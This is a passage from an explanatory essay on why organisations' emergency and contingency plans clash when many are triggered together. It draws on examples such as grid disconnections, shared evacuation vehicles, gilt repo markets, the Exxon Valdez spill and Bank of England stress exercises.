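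Knowing more about each other's plans would not have helped the owners, because they all had the same setting and had no right to change it. The mistake was in the rule, which was designed around a single installation without regard to what a million would do together.

Engineers fixed the problem in two ways. New installations had to reduce output gradually, by 40% for each hertz above 50.2. With 10,000 MW of panels, a rise to 50.3 Hz then removes about 400 MW instead of all 10,000. Many older installations could only switch on or off, so engineers refitted them to disconnect at different frequencies. The gradual rule is just as uniform as the old one, which suggests that uniformity is dangerous mainly when everybody makes a large, abrupt change at the same point.

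Data centres have a similar weakness. Savalia notes that companies copied designs from one campus to the next, which left thousands of devices with nearly identical settings. In the valve example, any difference between the two companies' settings did damage. The data centres' settings also needed to fit the utility's, but differences among the data centres themselves would have helped. Suppose all 1,260 MW that left at the third dip in 2024 used a trigger of three. If owners had instead split that load equally between triggers of three, four and five, a third would have left at 16 seconds, another third would have left at 21 seconds, and the last 420 MW would have stayed.

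The new American rules could bring back the German problem in a milder form. They set a minimum, so owners can choose to stay connected through worse disturbances than the rules require. But if staying connected costs an owner money and mostly benefits others, many owners will probably set their equipment to disconnect as soon as the rules allow. A disturbance slightly worse than the minimum could then disconnect all of their sites at once. PJM expects data centres and similar sites to add as much as 30,000 MW of demand to its grid by 2030.

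## Plans that count on the same help

Many response plans depend on outside help, such as a contractor's vehicles or a bank's cash, and the supplier may have promised the same help to several other organisations. By contrast, a data centre that leaves the grid switches to batteries and generators it owns.

Suppose an event sets off *n* plans, plan *i* needs an amount *rᵢ* of some resource, and an amount *R* is available during the event. The plans can be jointly feasible, meaning that their owners can carry them all out at once, only if

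*r₁* + *r₂* + … + *rₙ* ≤ *R*

Checking the plans one at a time shows only that each *rᵢ* is no larger than *R*. Every plan can pass that check even when the *rᵢ* add up to several times *R*.

### Ten nursing homes and twenty vehicles

Suppose ten nursing homes each need five vehicles to evacuate, and all have contracts with the same company, which owns 20. An inspector who read one home's plan would approve it, since the company has four times as many vehicles as that home needs. The company could supply four homes at once, so an inspector would find the shortage only by checking at least five of the plans together.

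How much this matters depends on why homes evacuate. Suppose each home has a 2% chance of evacuating in a given year, for reasons of its own such as a kitchen fire. There are 252 ways to pick five homes out of ten, so the chance that exactly five evacuate in the same year is

252 × 0.02⁵ × 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.0000007

or about 7 in 10 million, and the chance of six or more adds almost nothing. The true risk of a shortage is lower still, because evacuations in the same year rarely fall on the same day. On those odds the company could reasonably sign all ten contracts.

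Now suppose that the 2% is the chance of a storm that hits all ten homes. The chance of a shortage is then 2%, about 27,000 times higher. If the storm hits, the homes need 50 vehicles in total, and six of the ten cannot evacuate.

Each home's chance of evacuating is 2% in both cases, so a home can't tell from its own records which case it is in. Even if the storm accounts for only a twentieth of each home's risk, or 0.1% a year, a shortage is still more than a thousand times more likely than if every evacuation were independent. The shared causes that make backup plans fail together also make organisations call for help at the same time.

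The homes could protect themselves with reserve contracts. Suppose a company outside the storm's reach will keep five vehicles ready for a home for £8,000 a year. Being left behind in a storm costs a home £1 million, so a home that was sure to be left behind whenever a storm came would lose an average of £20,000 a year. The local company draws lots to decide which four homes it serves.

| | Homes with a reserve contract | Homes left behind in a storm | Total expected cost per year |
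|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated plans | 0 | 6 | £120,000 |
| Equilibrium plans | 4 | 2 | £72,000 |
| Joint optimum | 6 | 0 | £48,000 |

If the homes plan in isolation, each expects to get its five vehicles, so none buys a reserve contract. If they know about each other, the first to consider a contract faces a 60% chance of being left behind, at an average cost of £12,000 a year, so it buys one for £8,000. Once four homes have bought contracts, the other six are competing for four places. Each has a one-in-three chance of being left behind, at an average cost of about £6,700 a year, so it won't pay £8,000 for a contract. A fifth contract would prevent £20,000 of expected harm, but its buyer would get only a third of that benefit. The rest would go to the other five homes, whose odds in the draw would improve.

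Replacing the draw with a published order of priority would fix this. The six homes at the bottom would know the company would leave them behind, so each would pay £8,000 to avoid a loss of £20,000.

### Hurricanes in Mississippi and Florida

Hospitals and nursing homes faced this kind of shortage during the American hurricanes of 2004 and 2005. *Disaster Preparedness* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, draws on interviews with officials from eight facilities in Mississippi that had been through Hurricane Katrina and six in Florida. Administrators had signed contracts with transport companies, but in several communities neighbouring facilities had contracts with the same companies. This arrangement might work for a small evacuation, but it did not work when many facilities needed to leave at once.

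The storms also damaged local ambulances, and one Florida hospital had arranged its transport through the local emergency operations centre, which the hurricane destroyed. A bus company wanted 24 hours' notice. Another nursing home had a bus contract but could not get vehicles with power lifts for its residents, most of whom used electric wheelchairs. So *R* fell just as the demand for vehicles rose. If a storm wrecked half of the 20 vehicles in the example, only two of the ten homes could leave.

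Federal rules already required hospitals and nursing homes to plan for emergencies, and inspectors checked whether they complied. A facility could meet these rules with a contract for vehicles that its neighbours were also counting on.

Federal help also depended on local vehicles. The National Disaster Medical System could move patients out of the region only from an assembly point, such as an airport, and it did not supply ambulances to get them there. GAO recommended that the federal government clarify how it would help get patients to the assembly point. The Department of Defense objected that state and local governments were responsible for short-distance transport, but those governments had run short of vehicles.

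Local officials in Mississippi did better when they ran out of ambulances after Katrina. They asked a national company they had a contract with to send more from Texas and Alabama, much as a nursing home might use a reserve contract. Interviews at 14 facilities can't establish how common the shortages were, but they show that a signed contract did not guarantee a vehicle.

### Gilts, repo and the crisis of 2022

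Cash can run short in a crisis for the same reasons that vehicles can. The UK government borrows money by selling bonds called gilts. Most gilts make fixed payments, so when interest rates rise, existing gilts fall in price and their yield, the return a new buyer would get, goes up.

A firm can turn gilts into cash through repo, short for "repurchase agreement". It sells a bond and promises to buy it back soon afterwards for slightly more. This is in effect a loan with the bond as security. The lender usually advances a little less than the bond is worth, and the difference is called the haircut. With a haircut of 2%, gilts worth £100 million bring in £98 million. If the haircut doubles when the loan comes up for renewal, the borrower needs another £2 million in cash.

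Many borrowers in this market are non-bank financial firms, such as pension schemes, insurers, hedge funds and other investment funds. Unlike banks, these firms ordinarily can't borrow from the Bank of England when they need cash, so many of them count on the banks for it.

Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds are among the most exposed. A pension scheme must pay its members for decades, and the sum it needs today to cover those payments rises when interest rates fall. Gilts also gain value when rates fall, so LDI funds hold them on the schemes' behalf and borrow to buy more than the schemes' money alone could.

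Suppose an LDI fund has £100 million from pension schemes, borrows £200 million and holds £300 million of gilts, three times its own money. If gilts lose a tenth of their value, its holding falls to £270 million and its own money to £70 million. To restore the original ratio, the fund can sell £60 million of gilts and repay debt, or the schemes can pay in £20 million. The fund therefore sells £3 of gilts for every £1 that the schemes fail to supply in time.

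In September 2022 gilt yields jumped, and many LDI funds needed money at the same time. They sold gilts, which pushed prices down and left them needing still more money. According to the Bank of England (2024), LDI funds and pension schemes sold about £38 billion of gilts in the first three weeks. The Bank had to buy gilts to steady the market.

The Bank compares three weeks of sales, £38 billion, with one day of average trading in long-dated gilts, which was £12 billion at the time. Spread evenly, the sales come to about £2.5 billion a day, or a fifth of normal trading. The sales still did great damage, probably because the funds all needed to sell for the same reason and few other investors had a reason to buy.

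A plan to sell gilts would have worked for a fund selling alone. But a fund that knew others had the same plan might have sold even sooner, because waiting would mean a worse price. Similarly, each of the two factories that shared a repair crew had a reason to call it early once it knew about the other.

### An imaginary crisis for fifty firms

In June 2023 the Bank of England launched a system-wide exploratory scenario, an exercise to find out how firms' responses to a market shock would combine. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. The Bank said they accounted for more than 60% of gilt trading in 2023 and an estimated 90% or more of the market for liability-driven investment with borrowed money.

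The firms received a scenario with daily figures for about 40 market variables. In it, geopolitical tensions suddenly worsen, and over ten working days gilt yields rise by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in 2022. The extra yield that investors demand on corporate bonds rises by 1.3 percentage points, and a medium-sized hedge fund outside the exercise collapses.

In the first round, each firm worked out how the shock would affect it and what it would do. The Bank added up the answers, along with estimates for firms that weren't taking part, and compared what firms expected of each other. It then told participants about likely mismatches and worsened the scenario's conditions in the corporate bond and repo markets to reflect the first-round answers. In the second round, firms said whether they would respond differently.

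The first-round answers resemble plans made in isolation, although the scenario already included falling prices, so firms weren't assuming that the rest of the market would stay the same. The second round let firms revise their answers once. As the pipeline valve example showed, planners who revise once, all at the same time, may not reach an equilibrium or even get near it.

### Extra repo that most banks would refuse

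More than half of the participating fund managers saw extra repo as a way to meet at least some urgent cash needs. Banks would have renewed existing repo for almost all of the participating non-bank entities, but would have lent more to fewer than 20% of them. Among the managers who counted on extra repo, over a third had at least one fund that no bank in the exercise would have lent more to.

The banks had the money and could also borrow from the Bank of England, which lent them £20 billion over the two weeks. They held back mainly because they feared that borrowers might default, and the hedge fund's collapse had added to that fear. In the nursing home example, the company would own 50 vehicles but refuse to send most of them out in a storm. Many banks also raised their haircuts, often to double the original level, so even a renewed loan could bring in less cash. The participating firms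 could absorb that without drastic action.

Much of this mismatch arises because fund managers don't know the banks' plans. A manager who expected a refusal could hold more cash or arrange repo with more banks. The manager might still hold too little cash, though, because idle cash lowers the fund's returns and part of the benefit of holding it goes to other investors, who are hurt when a fund has to sell assets in a hurry. The homes that knew about each other bought too few reserve contracts for the same reason.

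The Bank of England also asked banks which clients they would cut off first if they had to reduce their gilt repo lending by 15%. Most would protect their larger and preferred clients. Hedge funds would lose the most, about 30% of what they had been borrowing. So the banks have a rough order of priority, but many clients underestimate how much their access could shrink, which suggests they don't know their place in it. The exercise probably made repo look easier to get than it would be for a typical firm, since most participants were large.

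### From £16.5 billion of requests to unsold bonds

The shock left non-bank firms facing about £94 billion of margin calls (demands for more security), mostly because their positions had lost value. They met most of their needs by handing over gilts and other assets they held in reserve. LDI funds then wanted to rebuild their reserves quickly, and the Bank estimated that they would ask pension schemes for £16.5 billion.

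In most cases the request for money would trigger a response plan, with the fund managers following instructions, agreed in advance, to sell particular assets. Schemes were keen to pay because any that didn't do so within about a week would lose some of their protection against falling interest rates. They would withdraw money from money market funds, which hold safe short-term assets, and from funds that hold corporate bonds or bundles of loans such as mortgages. They would also sell some assets directly. The corporate bond funds would have to sell about £7 billion of assets to pay the schemes, perhaps half of it in sterling markets.

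| Investment-grade sterling corporate bonds | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| LDI funds and pension schemes want to sell | £4 billion |
| Insurers want to sell | £1.5 billion |
| Other investors' funds want to sell | £1 billion |
| Banks want to sell, to reduce their own risk | £1 billion |
| Banks would buy and hold as dealers | £4 billion |
| Normal trading in a day | £1 billion |

Pension schemes and LDI funds alone could have used up the full amount the banks were willing to hold. Five banks accounted for 85% of that amount. About £3 billion of sell orders went unfilled.

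Other investors might have bought the bonds at lower prices, but not within two weeks. They needed time to study the companies that issued the bonds and to be sure that prices had stopped falling. Some would have needed repo to pay for their purchases. A shortage of repo can therefore add sellers and remove buyers at the same time.

When the Bank lowered bond prices further in the second round, some insurers and pension schemes bought, but about £2 billion of orders remained unfilled. Most sellers kept selling. The firms had by then heard how the market was coping, so ignorance can't explain these sales. An externality may explain part of them, because a scheme that sells bears only a little of the fall in price it causes. But many owners were also unable to change their plans in time. Managers with authority to sell a scheme's assets had very little freedom to depart from the agreed list,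 and larger schemes that decided for themselves also expected departures to be difficult. Agreeing on the sales in advance had let schemes raise the money within a week, but it also meant that the price hardly affected what they sold.

The gilt market held up better. Non-bank firms sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, an eighth as much as was sold in those three weeks of 2022, and banks and hedge funds bought them. LDI funds had more in reserve and much less debt than in 2022. But the sales used up 70% of what banks would hold as dealers at the prices in the scenario, and another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest. Banks had also bought £2.2 billion to suit their own positions, which they might not have done on a different date.

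### Other expectations that did not match

Firms predicted each other's behaviour best when it followed from a simple calculation or a written agreement. For example, they could work out the margin calls that a given fall in prices would trigger, and what pension schemes had already agreed to do.

They were much worse at predicting initial margin, a deposit that clearing houses take from both sides of a trade in case one defaults. The clearing house members' median estimate was nine times the clearing houses' own figure. Many members had extrapolated from recent crises, but the clearing houses' models already included those crises, so the deposits rose by less than 5%. This error would have led firms to set aside cash they didn't need. The Bank of England warns that firms could instead underestimate initial margin after a long calm period.

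Many firms base their risk limits on recent market data, so calm periods could also loosen those limits together. When trouble comes, the limits would tighten together, and many firms would want to sell at once, even if none had copied another's plan.

Managers of money market funds found it hard to predict how much their investors would withdraw. Some companies manage both an LDI fund and the money market fund it would take cash from, so they could have checked the LDI fund's likely withdrawals internally. The Bank found mixed evidence on how well they used that information.

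Several participants raised a problem more like the one with the nursing homes' vehicles. Asset managers increasingly outsource trading and administration, and one provider may work for many of them. In a crisis, all of those clients would send it extra work at the same time. Some participants had brought the work back in-house for this reason.

### How much weight the exercise can bear

The shock was hypothetical, so the results reflect what firms expected to do. The Bank of England notes that banks' decision makers might be more cautious about buying bonds in a real crisis. It also had to estimate how pension schemes outside the exercise would respond.

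The shortage of extra repo did little harm even in the scenario. Firms wanted only small amounts, a few willing banks could have supplied most of it, and firms that were refused could use their own cash or withdraw from money market funds. The exercise is therefore strong evidence that the firms' expectations were inconsistent, but not that this would have caused a crisis. The Bank also did not find that falling corporate bond prices would force firms to make further large sales, as falling gilt prices had in 2022.

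The results also depend on the starting date. At the end of October 2023, hedge funds were lending more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. A year later they were net borrowers of about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if banks then cut repo lending to them by 10% during a similar shock, hedge funds might sell up to £5 billion of gilts. That would more than double the sales in the scenario and use up the amount banks would be willing to hold. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the gilt and repo markets as working well. Hedge funds' net repo borrowing had fallen somewhat since July, but their leverage was still high by historical standards.

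After the exercise, the Bank continued to prepare a facility to lend directly to pension schemes, insurers and LDI funds if the gilt market stopped working. The facility would add to the help available, but it would lend only against gilts, so a scheme that planned to raise cash by selling corporate bonds might still find no buyer.

### A second exercise, on private markets

In December 2025 the Bank of England launched a similar exercise on private markets, where investors lend to companies or buy stakes in them without using public exchanges. According to the Bank's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), 46 banks, insurers, pension funds and other investors agreed to take part. The Bank again planned two rounds, with firms learning between rounds how others had behaved.

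The scenario is a long recession rather than a two-week panic. Trading Center's Italian article *Bank of England studia il contagio del credito privato* reports that UK output falls to 4% below its starting level in the second year, and that many companies need to replace maturing loans in the third, when money is still hard to raise. A lender that cuts back may be acting prudently, but the companies' plans depend on somebody lending. If each lender assumes another will step in, possibly none will, as with the towns below the dam.

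As of 18 November 2026, the Bank had not published its findings on how the firms responded in the first round. Trading Center, citing a Bloomberg report from that day, said the interim results were close to publication. The Bank expects to publish its final report in 2027.

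## Why organisations overlook how their plans interact

Many fund managers in the Bank of England's first exercise counted on loans that banks would have refused. A payoff table can show the losses from a wrong expectation, but it assumes what each planner knows and doesn't explain it. Research on organisations offers several reasons why planners know so little about each other's plans.

### Coordination neglect

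To do a large task, a group must divide it and then join the parts. *Coordination neglect* (Heath and Staudenmayer, 2000) argued that people pay more attention to dividing the task than to joining the parts. People also focus on improving individual parts, especially by making them more specialised, even when the parts work only in combination. When they try to join the parts, they communicate too little, and they find it hardest to make themselves understood by specialists in other fields.

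Dividing a task is hard enough to use up a planner's attention. Raveendran, Puranam and Warglien (2015) note in *Object Salience in the Division of Labor* how quickly the options multiply. Four people can share out ten tasks in 4¹⁰ ways, more than a million, so people rely on shortcuts. Raveendran and colleagues propose that people tend to divide work by the objects it produces, such as the legs, seat and back of a chair, more than by activities, such as cutting, sanding and varnishing. A town that followed this shortcut would have one plan for the hospital and one for the waterworks, but perhaps none for keeping water flowing to the hospital.

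Staats, Milkman and Fox knew of no earlier published test of coordination neglect when they wrote *The team scaling fallacy* (2012). In their first experiment, 67 teams of two or four business students each copied a human figure made of 50 LEGO pieces. Only one member could look at the model at a time, so the team had to combine what its members had seen. At another university, 178 students estimated the total minutes of labour a team of two or four would need. Each could earn a bonus of $2, less five cents for every minute of error.

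The teams of four used more labour than the teams of two. The estimators expected this, but their estimates were more optimistic for the larger teams. They had no stake in the teams' success and earned more by being right, so self-interest doesn't explain the error.

On its own, the result is rather weak. Chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time in the direction Staats and colleagues predicted, or 8% counting both directions. The calculation also treats the teams' average times as exact, although they come from only 67 teams. But Staats and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment and in a software company's project records, which makes the result more believable.

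The US Navy's early campaign against German submarines illustrates how people can focus on individual parts. *Coordination Neglect* (Croshere, 2022) describes how an American admiral studying British methods sent home technical plans for equipment such as depth-charge launchers. The navy did not copy the British intelligence centre, which used reports of submarines to direct merchant ships and warships, until May 1943, when it created a similar unit called the Tenth Fleet. The navy sank 36 submarines in the 18 months before the change and 75 in the six months after. New ships and aircraft were also arriving, so these figures can't show how much the unit contributed. Conflicting goals are an unlikely explanation for the delay, because the whole navy wanted to sink submarines.

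Improving individual parts can even make the whole perform worse. *Knowledge Utilization, Coordination, and Team Performance* found that teams unable to coordinate performed worse when their members used specialised knowledge.

A well-known experiment shows why people communicate too little. Some participants tapped out the rhythms of familiar songs, and others tried to name them. Ott recounts that the listeners named only three of 120 songs, though the tappers had expected them to name about half. The tappers heard the melody in their heads and found it hard to imagine hearing only the taps. A planner who has used the same abbreviations for years may have similar trouble imagining how a plan reads to an outsider.

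Planners can also misread silence. Catherine Cramton studied 13 teams whose members worked in different places and found that they often lacked shared knowledge, partly because silence was hard to interpret (2001 summary, reproduced in Bernstein's *Group collaboration*). If the water company sends the hospital its plan and hears nothing, the hospital may have accepted the plan, or nobody there may have opened it.

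Most of this evidence concerns single teams or a single organisation. Neglect could be worse between organisations, because they have no common manager who might notice that the parts don't fit. But organisations also employ lawyers and contract managers to watch their dealings with others, at least where money changes hands. A study of several linked teams, described by Drexel LeBow, is somewhat closer to the case of separate organisations. The researchers used sensors to measure who spent time near whom. Groups of teams whose members interacted mainly within their own team, or mainly with other teams, made nearly twice as many errors as groups that balanced the two.

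With practice, organisations may become less likely to overlook how their plans interact. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Division of Labor and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, most groups eventually found an efficient way to divide their work, but some settled on a poor one. Organisations rarely get that much practice carrying out their response plans together, because serious incidents are uncommon.

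### Separate approval, unclear boundaries and secrecy

Even careful planners may work under rules that treat each plan separately. A supervisor usually has authority over one kind of organisation, and its checklist covers what a single plan should contain. Checking how plans fit together is also much more work than checking each one, because ten plans form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225.

When the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, five plans covered the immediate response to a spill. They belonged to national, regional and state authorities, the Coast Guard, and Alyeska, the company that ran the Alaska pipeline for seven oil companies. The sociologist Lee Clarke, in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, reports that state regulators approved Alyeska's plan, but judges the five plans together clearly inadequate for a major spill. The plans also contained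 detailed arrangements for the agencies to work together, so separate approval can't fully explain why they were inadequate.

Sometimes no one is responsible for problems that fall between two organisations. Managers answer for their own area, and a problem at its edge can look like somebody else's job. In 1984 a truck spilled US Navy torpedoes at a freeway junction near Denver during rush hour. Clarke recounts that the city needed nine hours to find any information on how to respond, which he attributes partly to the lack of clear jurisdictions. The navy presumably knew how to handle torpedoes, but no one had the job of making sure that a city on the route could reach the right person.

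Organisations also keep plans secret for commercial, legal or security reasons. Large banks in the United States must write plans for how they could be wound up if they failed. Part of each plan is confidential, because the details could help a competitor or alarm customers. But if two banks both expect to sell a business to the same buyer, neither may find out, although a regulator who reads both plans could. A utility may also keep its plan secret because a list of its weak points would help an attacker as well as its neighbours. Competition law can also make rivals wary of comparing plans.

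Finally, an organisation may be vague about its response on purpose. A bank that promises a client a loan in advance cannot then refuse it or charge more for it in a crisis. Central banks have long practised "constructive ambiguity", declining to say in advance which troubled banks they would rescue. A bank that was sure of a rescue would have less reason to be careful, and its creditors would have less reason to accept losses. But this vagueness means everyone else has to guess the organisation's response when making their own plans.

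### Plans that reassure outsiders

Clarke (1999) offers a more cynical explanation in *Mission Improbable*. He used the term "fantasy documents" for plans to rebuild society after a nuclear war, evacuate people around a damaged reactor and clean up huge oil spills. According to Guillén's (2001) review, Clarke's view is that organisations make unrealistic plans to reassure others that they can handle an emergency. Such a plan can reassure people even if it would never work alongside other organisations' plans.

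The Alaskan spill is a good case for testing this. Alyeska's plan included a scenario for a spill of 200,000 barrels.

| | Alyeska's scenario | The *Exxon Valdez* spill |
|---|---|---|
| Oil lost | 200,000 barrels | 260,000 barrels |
| Wind | 5 knots | 70 miles per hour by the third day |
| Floating barriers | On site within 5 hours | Around the ship after at least 35 hours |
| Work between agencies | No difficulties | Widespread complaints of poor coordination |

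The scenario assumed less wind than Alyeska's scenario for a spill one fiftieth of the size. On the day of the accident, 4,000 gallons of dispersant (a chemical that breaks up oil) were on hand, but an effective response would have needed nearly 500,000.

These details fit Clarke's argument well. Alyeska included the large spill only because state regulators insisted, gave it two pages of detail and called it "highly unlikely". In the scenario, Alyeska also assumed that other organisations' plans would all work, and checking that assumption would have made the document less reassuring.

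But some of the people who would have to respond seem to have believed in the system. When a Coast Guard vice-admiral heard about the accident, he said it was impossible because "we have the perfect system". In his report on the spill, Clarke himself put more weight on a shared habit of filtering out bad news than on any intention to reassure. Alyeska had weakened its spill team in the early 1980s, perhaps because it trusted its own assurances, or perhaps because it never expected to have to keep them.

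The spill gave Clarke the idea, so it is not an independent test of it either. In an account published by the University of Chicago Press, he recalls discovering that the town of Valdez had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. He first called such plans fantasy documents on that trip. According to Grist (2010), he has since applied the term to most corporate contingency plans. A few cases chosen for their extreme dangers can't establish that most of these plans are fantasies, since plans for ordinary emergencies get more practice and may be much more realistic.

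### Neglect or deliberate choice

Organisations may also see how their plans interact and leave the problem alone, because the burden of coordinating would outweigh the benefit to them.

Suppose two utilities could find and fix a clash between their plans by holding a joint exercise, which would cost each of them £30,000. Without it, there is a 10% chance that the clash does £1 million of harm. Each utility would bear £200,000 of that and their customers would bear the rest. The exercise would save each utility an average of £20,000, so neither wants to pay for it, even though it would prevent an average of £100,000 of harm for a total cost of £60,000.

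Small changes to these figures change the diagnosis. If the total harm were only £500,000, the exercise would cost £60,000 and save £50,000, so the utilities would jointly do best to skip it. If each utility instead bore £400,000, the exercise would save each of them £40,000, and utilities that still didn't hold it would probably have overlooked something.

A missing link between two plans does not by itself show that anyone made a mistake. Coordination takes attention, and *Organization Design for Complex Worlds* (2026) models an organisation that has limited attention and must decide whether to separate groups of tasks that are only loosely related. Ignoring a weak connection can be sensible if it frees attention for a stronger one. Some work also needs no coordination at all. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026) puts looking for security weaknesses in that category, but not sharing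 out a fleet of vehicles.

A comment under Foss (2010), in *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm*, suggests a way to tell whether organisations overlooked a clash between their plans or chose to leave it. The commenter argued that restricting what people may do, rather than simply instructing them, helps only if they would otherwise knowingly act against the team. So one could tell two organisations that their plans clash, without changing who pays. They had probably overlooked the clash if they then fix it, but had probably chosen to leave it if they fix it only once somebody shares the cost or a rule requires it.

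Public disclosure is an imperfect test because it can change incentives as well as knowledge. A firm that ignores a published warning may face lawsuits or embarrassment. A private warning would be a cleaner test, but it still would not distinguish organisations that never thought to look from those that decided looking was too expensive, since both might act once they were given the information.

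The clearest evidence of neglect is the LEGO experiment, where people gained nothing by being wrong, but it concerns individuals' estimates of one team's work. Evidence from real organisations is less clear and gives more support to deliberate choice. The largest sudden disconnection of data centres from the grid came well after NERC's public warning, although slow refits may explain part of the delay. If owners who did little after the warning change their settings soon after PJM's proposed rules take effect, neglect will be a poor explanation for the delay.

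In Alaska, Clarke considered whether Alyeska had simply wanted to save money. He found this explanation inadequate because other organisations, including the state regulators, had also accepted the plan. His argument is reasonable, but he also notes that 85% of the state government's budget came from oil, so the state may have had its own reasons not to demand expensive precautions.

After the spill, fishers asked Exxon and then the state to put floating barriers around Sawmill Bay, which had an important salmon hatchery. When neither did, the fishers pooled their money, bought barriers from as far away as Japan and Europe, and kept the oil out. Clarke thinks they succeeded because no bureaucracy held them back. They also depended on the salmon for their living, so they had a much stronger reason to act than the organisations with the plans.

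## Ways to coordinate plans, and what they cost

Organisations that want their plans to fit together can choose from five arrangements. The table lists them roughly in order of how much they require of the organisations.

| Arrangement | Failures it can cure | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Telling each other one's plans | Duplication, and the gaps and shortages that come from ignorance | Planners' interests conflict |
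| Common terms and interfaces | Incompatible protocols | Everyone adopts the same flaw |
| Joint exercises | Few directly, though they can reveal all four | Nobody has to act on the findings |
| Assigned responsibilities | Gaps and duplication | The owner lacks the means, or nobody foresaw the danger |
| Single command | All four, among those who accept it | The commander lacks local knowledge, or outsiders don't take orders |

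### Telling each other

Disclosure helps most when planners want to match each other's choices but doubt that the others will do the same. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992) had pairs of players choose between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option gave a player 800 points whatever the other did. The risky one gave each player 1,000 points if both chose it, but nothing to a player who chose it alone. A player should therefore take the risk only if the other is at least 80% likely to take it too, whereas the fire chief choosing a radio system needed a likelihood of only one third.

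Without messages, almost every pair played safe. When one player could first announce a choice, 53% of pairs reached the 1,000-point outcome, and when both could, 91% did. The announcements weren't binding, but a player who meant to play safe gained nothing by announcing the other choice, so the other player had good reason to believe the announcement. When only one player could make an announcement, that player still had to guess whether the other would follow.

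Three years earlier, the same economists had tested a game in which both players wanted to make the same choice but each preferred a different one, like the port and the railway with their message formats.

| Pairs that reached a good outcome | No messages | One player announces | Both announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players prefer the same match | Almost none | 53% | 91% |
| Each player prefers a different match | Under half | About 95% | A little over half |

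In the second game, two announcements helped far less than one, because players often announced their own favourites and so still disagreed. Organisations with a common goal should therefore probably all declare their plans, while those that each prefer their own standard may do better if one declares and the rest follow. The experimenters decided who would speak, but the port and the railway would have to settle that themselves, which might be as hard as choosing a format.

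The 1992 paper also tested games with an extra option that paid both players well if both chose it, although each could gain by switching to another option. One-way messages still helped in those games, but two-way messages sometimes did not.

Disclosure does least against an externality, since no message would have given the water company a reason to hold the pressure.

Some information is easy to share because nobody gains by hiding it. Information about cyber threats is one example, since an attacker is usually a common enemy. In July 2026 the Bank of England launched a forum where financial firms with access to advanced AI models exchange information about cyber threats and defences with regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). By contrast, a bank would have much more reason to hide which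 clients it would stop lending to first.

### Common terms and interfaces

Organisations can also agree on only the parts of their plans that others must deal with, and keep the rest to themselves. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades, could do more of this. The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Global International Default Simulation* (2026) describes how 38 of them rehearsed the default of the same imaginary member in November 2025.

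The clearing houses and their members managed to run their procedures at the same time, but Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes 2025 CCP Global Default Simulation findings* reports that their processes and communication were not standardised. After a default, a clearing house tries to move the failed member's clients to another member, and many clearing houses send the information one client at a time. According to PostTrade 360's *Clearing system is default ready but CCP drill surfaces AML KYC strains*, participants thought combining this information could speed up the work, and they also asked for common data standards.

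In the same exercise, several clearing houses needed the same scarce specialists at once, such as traders who could hedge the failed member's positions. Standards would not have solved this problem. A common format might help a trader deal with each request faster, but if five clearing houses want the same trader in the same hour, some of them still have to wait.

Changing a standard across a whole industry can also take a very long time. In a 2025 speech published by the Bank of England, Liz Oakes of the Financial Policy Committee gave the example of encryption. Banks and their suppliers need to move to a kind that a quantum computer could not break, and if they move separately they may create new weaknesses in how they share data. She pointed out that some securities still exist on paper, and that finance took decades to stop relying on faxes for some purposes.

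### Rehearsing together in British finance

In a joint exercise, organisations respond to the same invented incident and see how their responses combine. Unlike exchanging documents, this can reveal problems that nobody knew to ask about.

In Britain, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) organises the largest exercises of this kind for finance. The Bank of England set it up in 2015. According to the Bank's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*, the group has about 25 members from banks, insurers, market infrastructure, the financial authorities and the National Cyber Security Centre. A senior regulator and an executive of the trade body UK Finance chair it jointly. The group also produces voluntary guidance and contingency tools for firms.

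The exercises predate the group. In 2013, about 220 people from 20 institutions took part in Waking Shark II, a one-day simulated cyber-attack. ITPro's *Bank of England to simulate cyber attacks to test threat response* reports the conclusion that a single organisation should oversee what the banking sector tells the public during an attack.

Changes made after a 2016 exercise seem to have helped financial firms coordinate. On 9 November 2018, 29 of the most important firms and infrastructure providers responded to a simulated cyber-attack that grew worse through the day. The Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* (2019) reports that, working through UK Finance, they agreed on joint public statements in under an hour, and it credits the earlier changes for this.

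The exercise also exposed weaknesses. Senior managers coordinated well, but operational staff did so less well. When firms suspected that their systems held corrupted data, they differed widely in how readily they would suspend a service, which could have serious effects on the rest of the market. In a written task after the exercise, firms considered how to help a large bank that could not operate. They could do little for its customers because each bank stored its data differently.

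These findings call for different remedies. The data problem is an incompatible protocol, which a common format could solve. Firms also disagree about what should trigger a suspension of services. Some of that disagreement may be sensible, since a firm that can check its data quickly has less need to stop. But if one bank keeps sending payments to another that has stopped receiving them, their plans conflict.

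The sector later returned to the problem of a paralysed bank. UK Finance says the sector's tools now include principles for an "operationally paralysed firm", and the two-day exercise in 2022 simulated the paralysis of a globally important bank. It is harder to tell whether one bank could now serve another's customers, because organisers have published little about the results of later exercises.

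The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) announces an exercise in which a major infrastructure failure forced the whole sector to shut down and restart, but gives no findings. HM Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) also gives no findings, though it says that authorities "successfully concluded" a simulated cyber-attack on all seven countries in May 2026. Completing an exercise isn't evidence that the plans worked, and an exercise that exposed many clashes might be more useful than one that exposed none. There are good reasons to keep some findings from attackers, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the exercises are worth the effort.

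In October 2026 CMORG simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider. Business Quarter adds that the financial authorities planned to rehearse their own coordination in December, in a scenario where several incidents involving advanced AI happen at once, and that the Bank's 2027 operational resilience stress test would include a similar threat.

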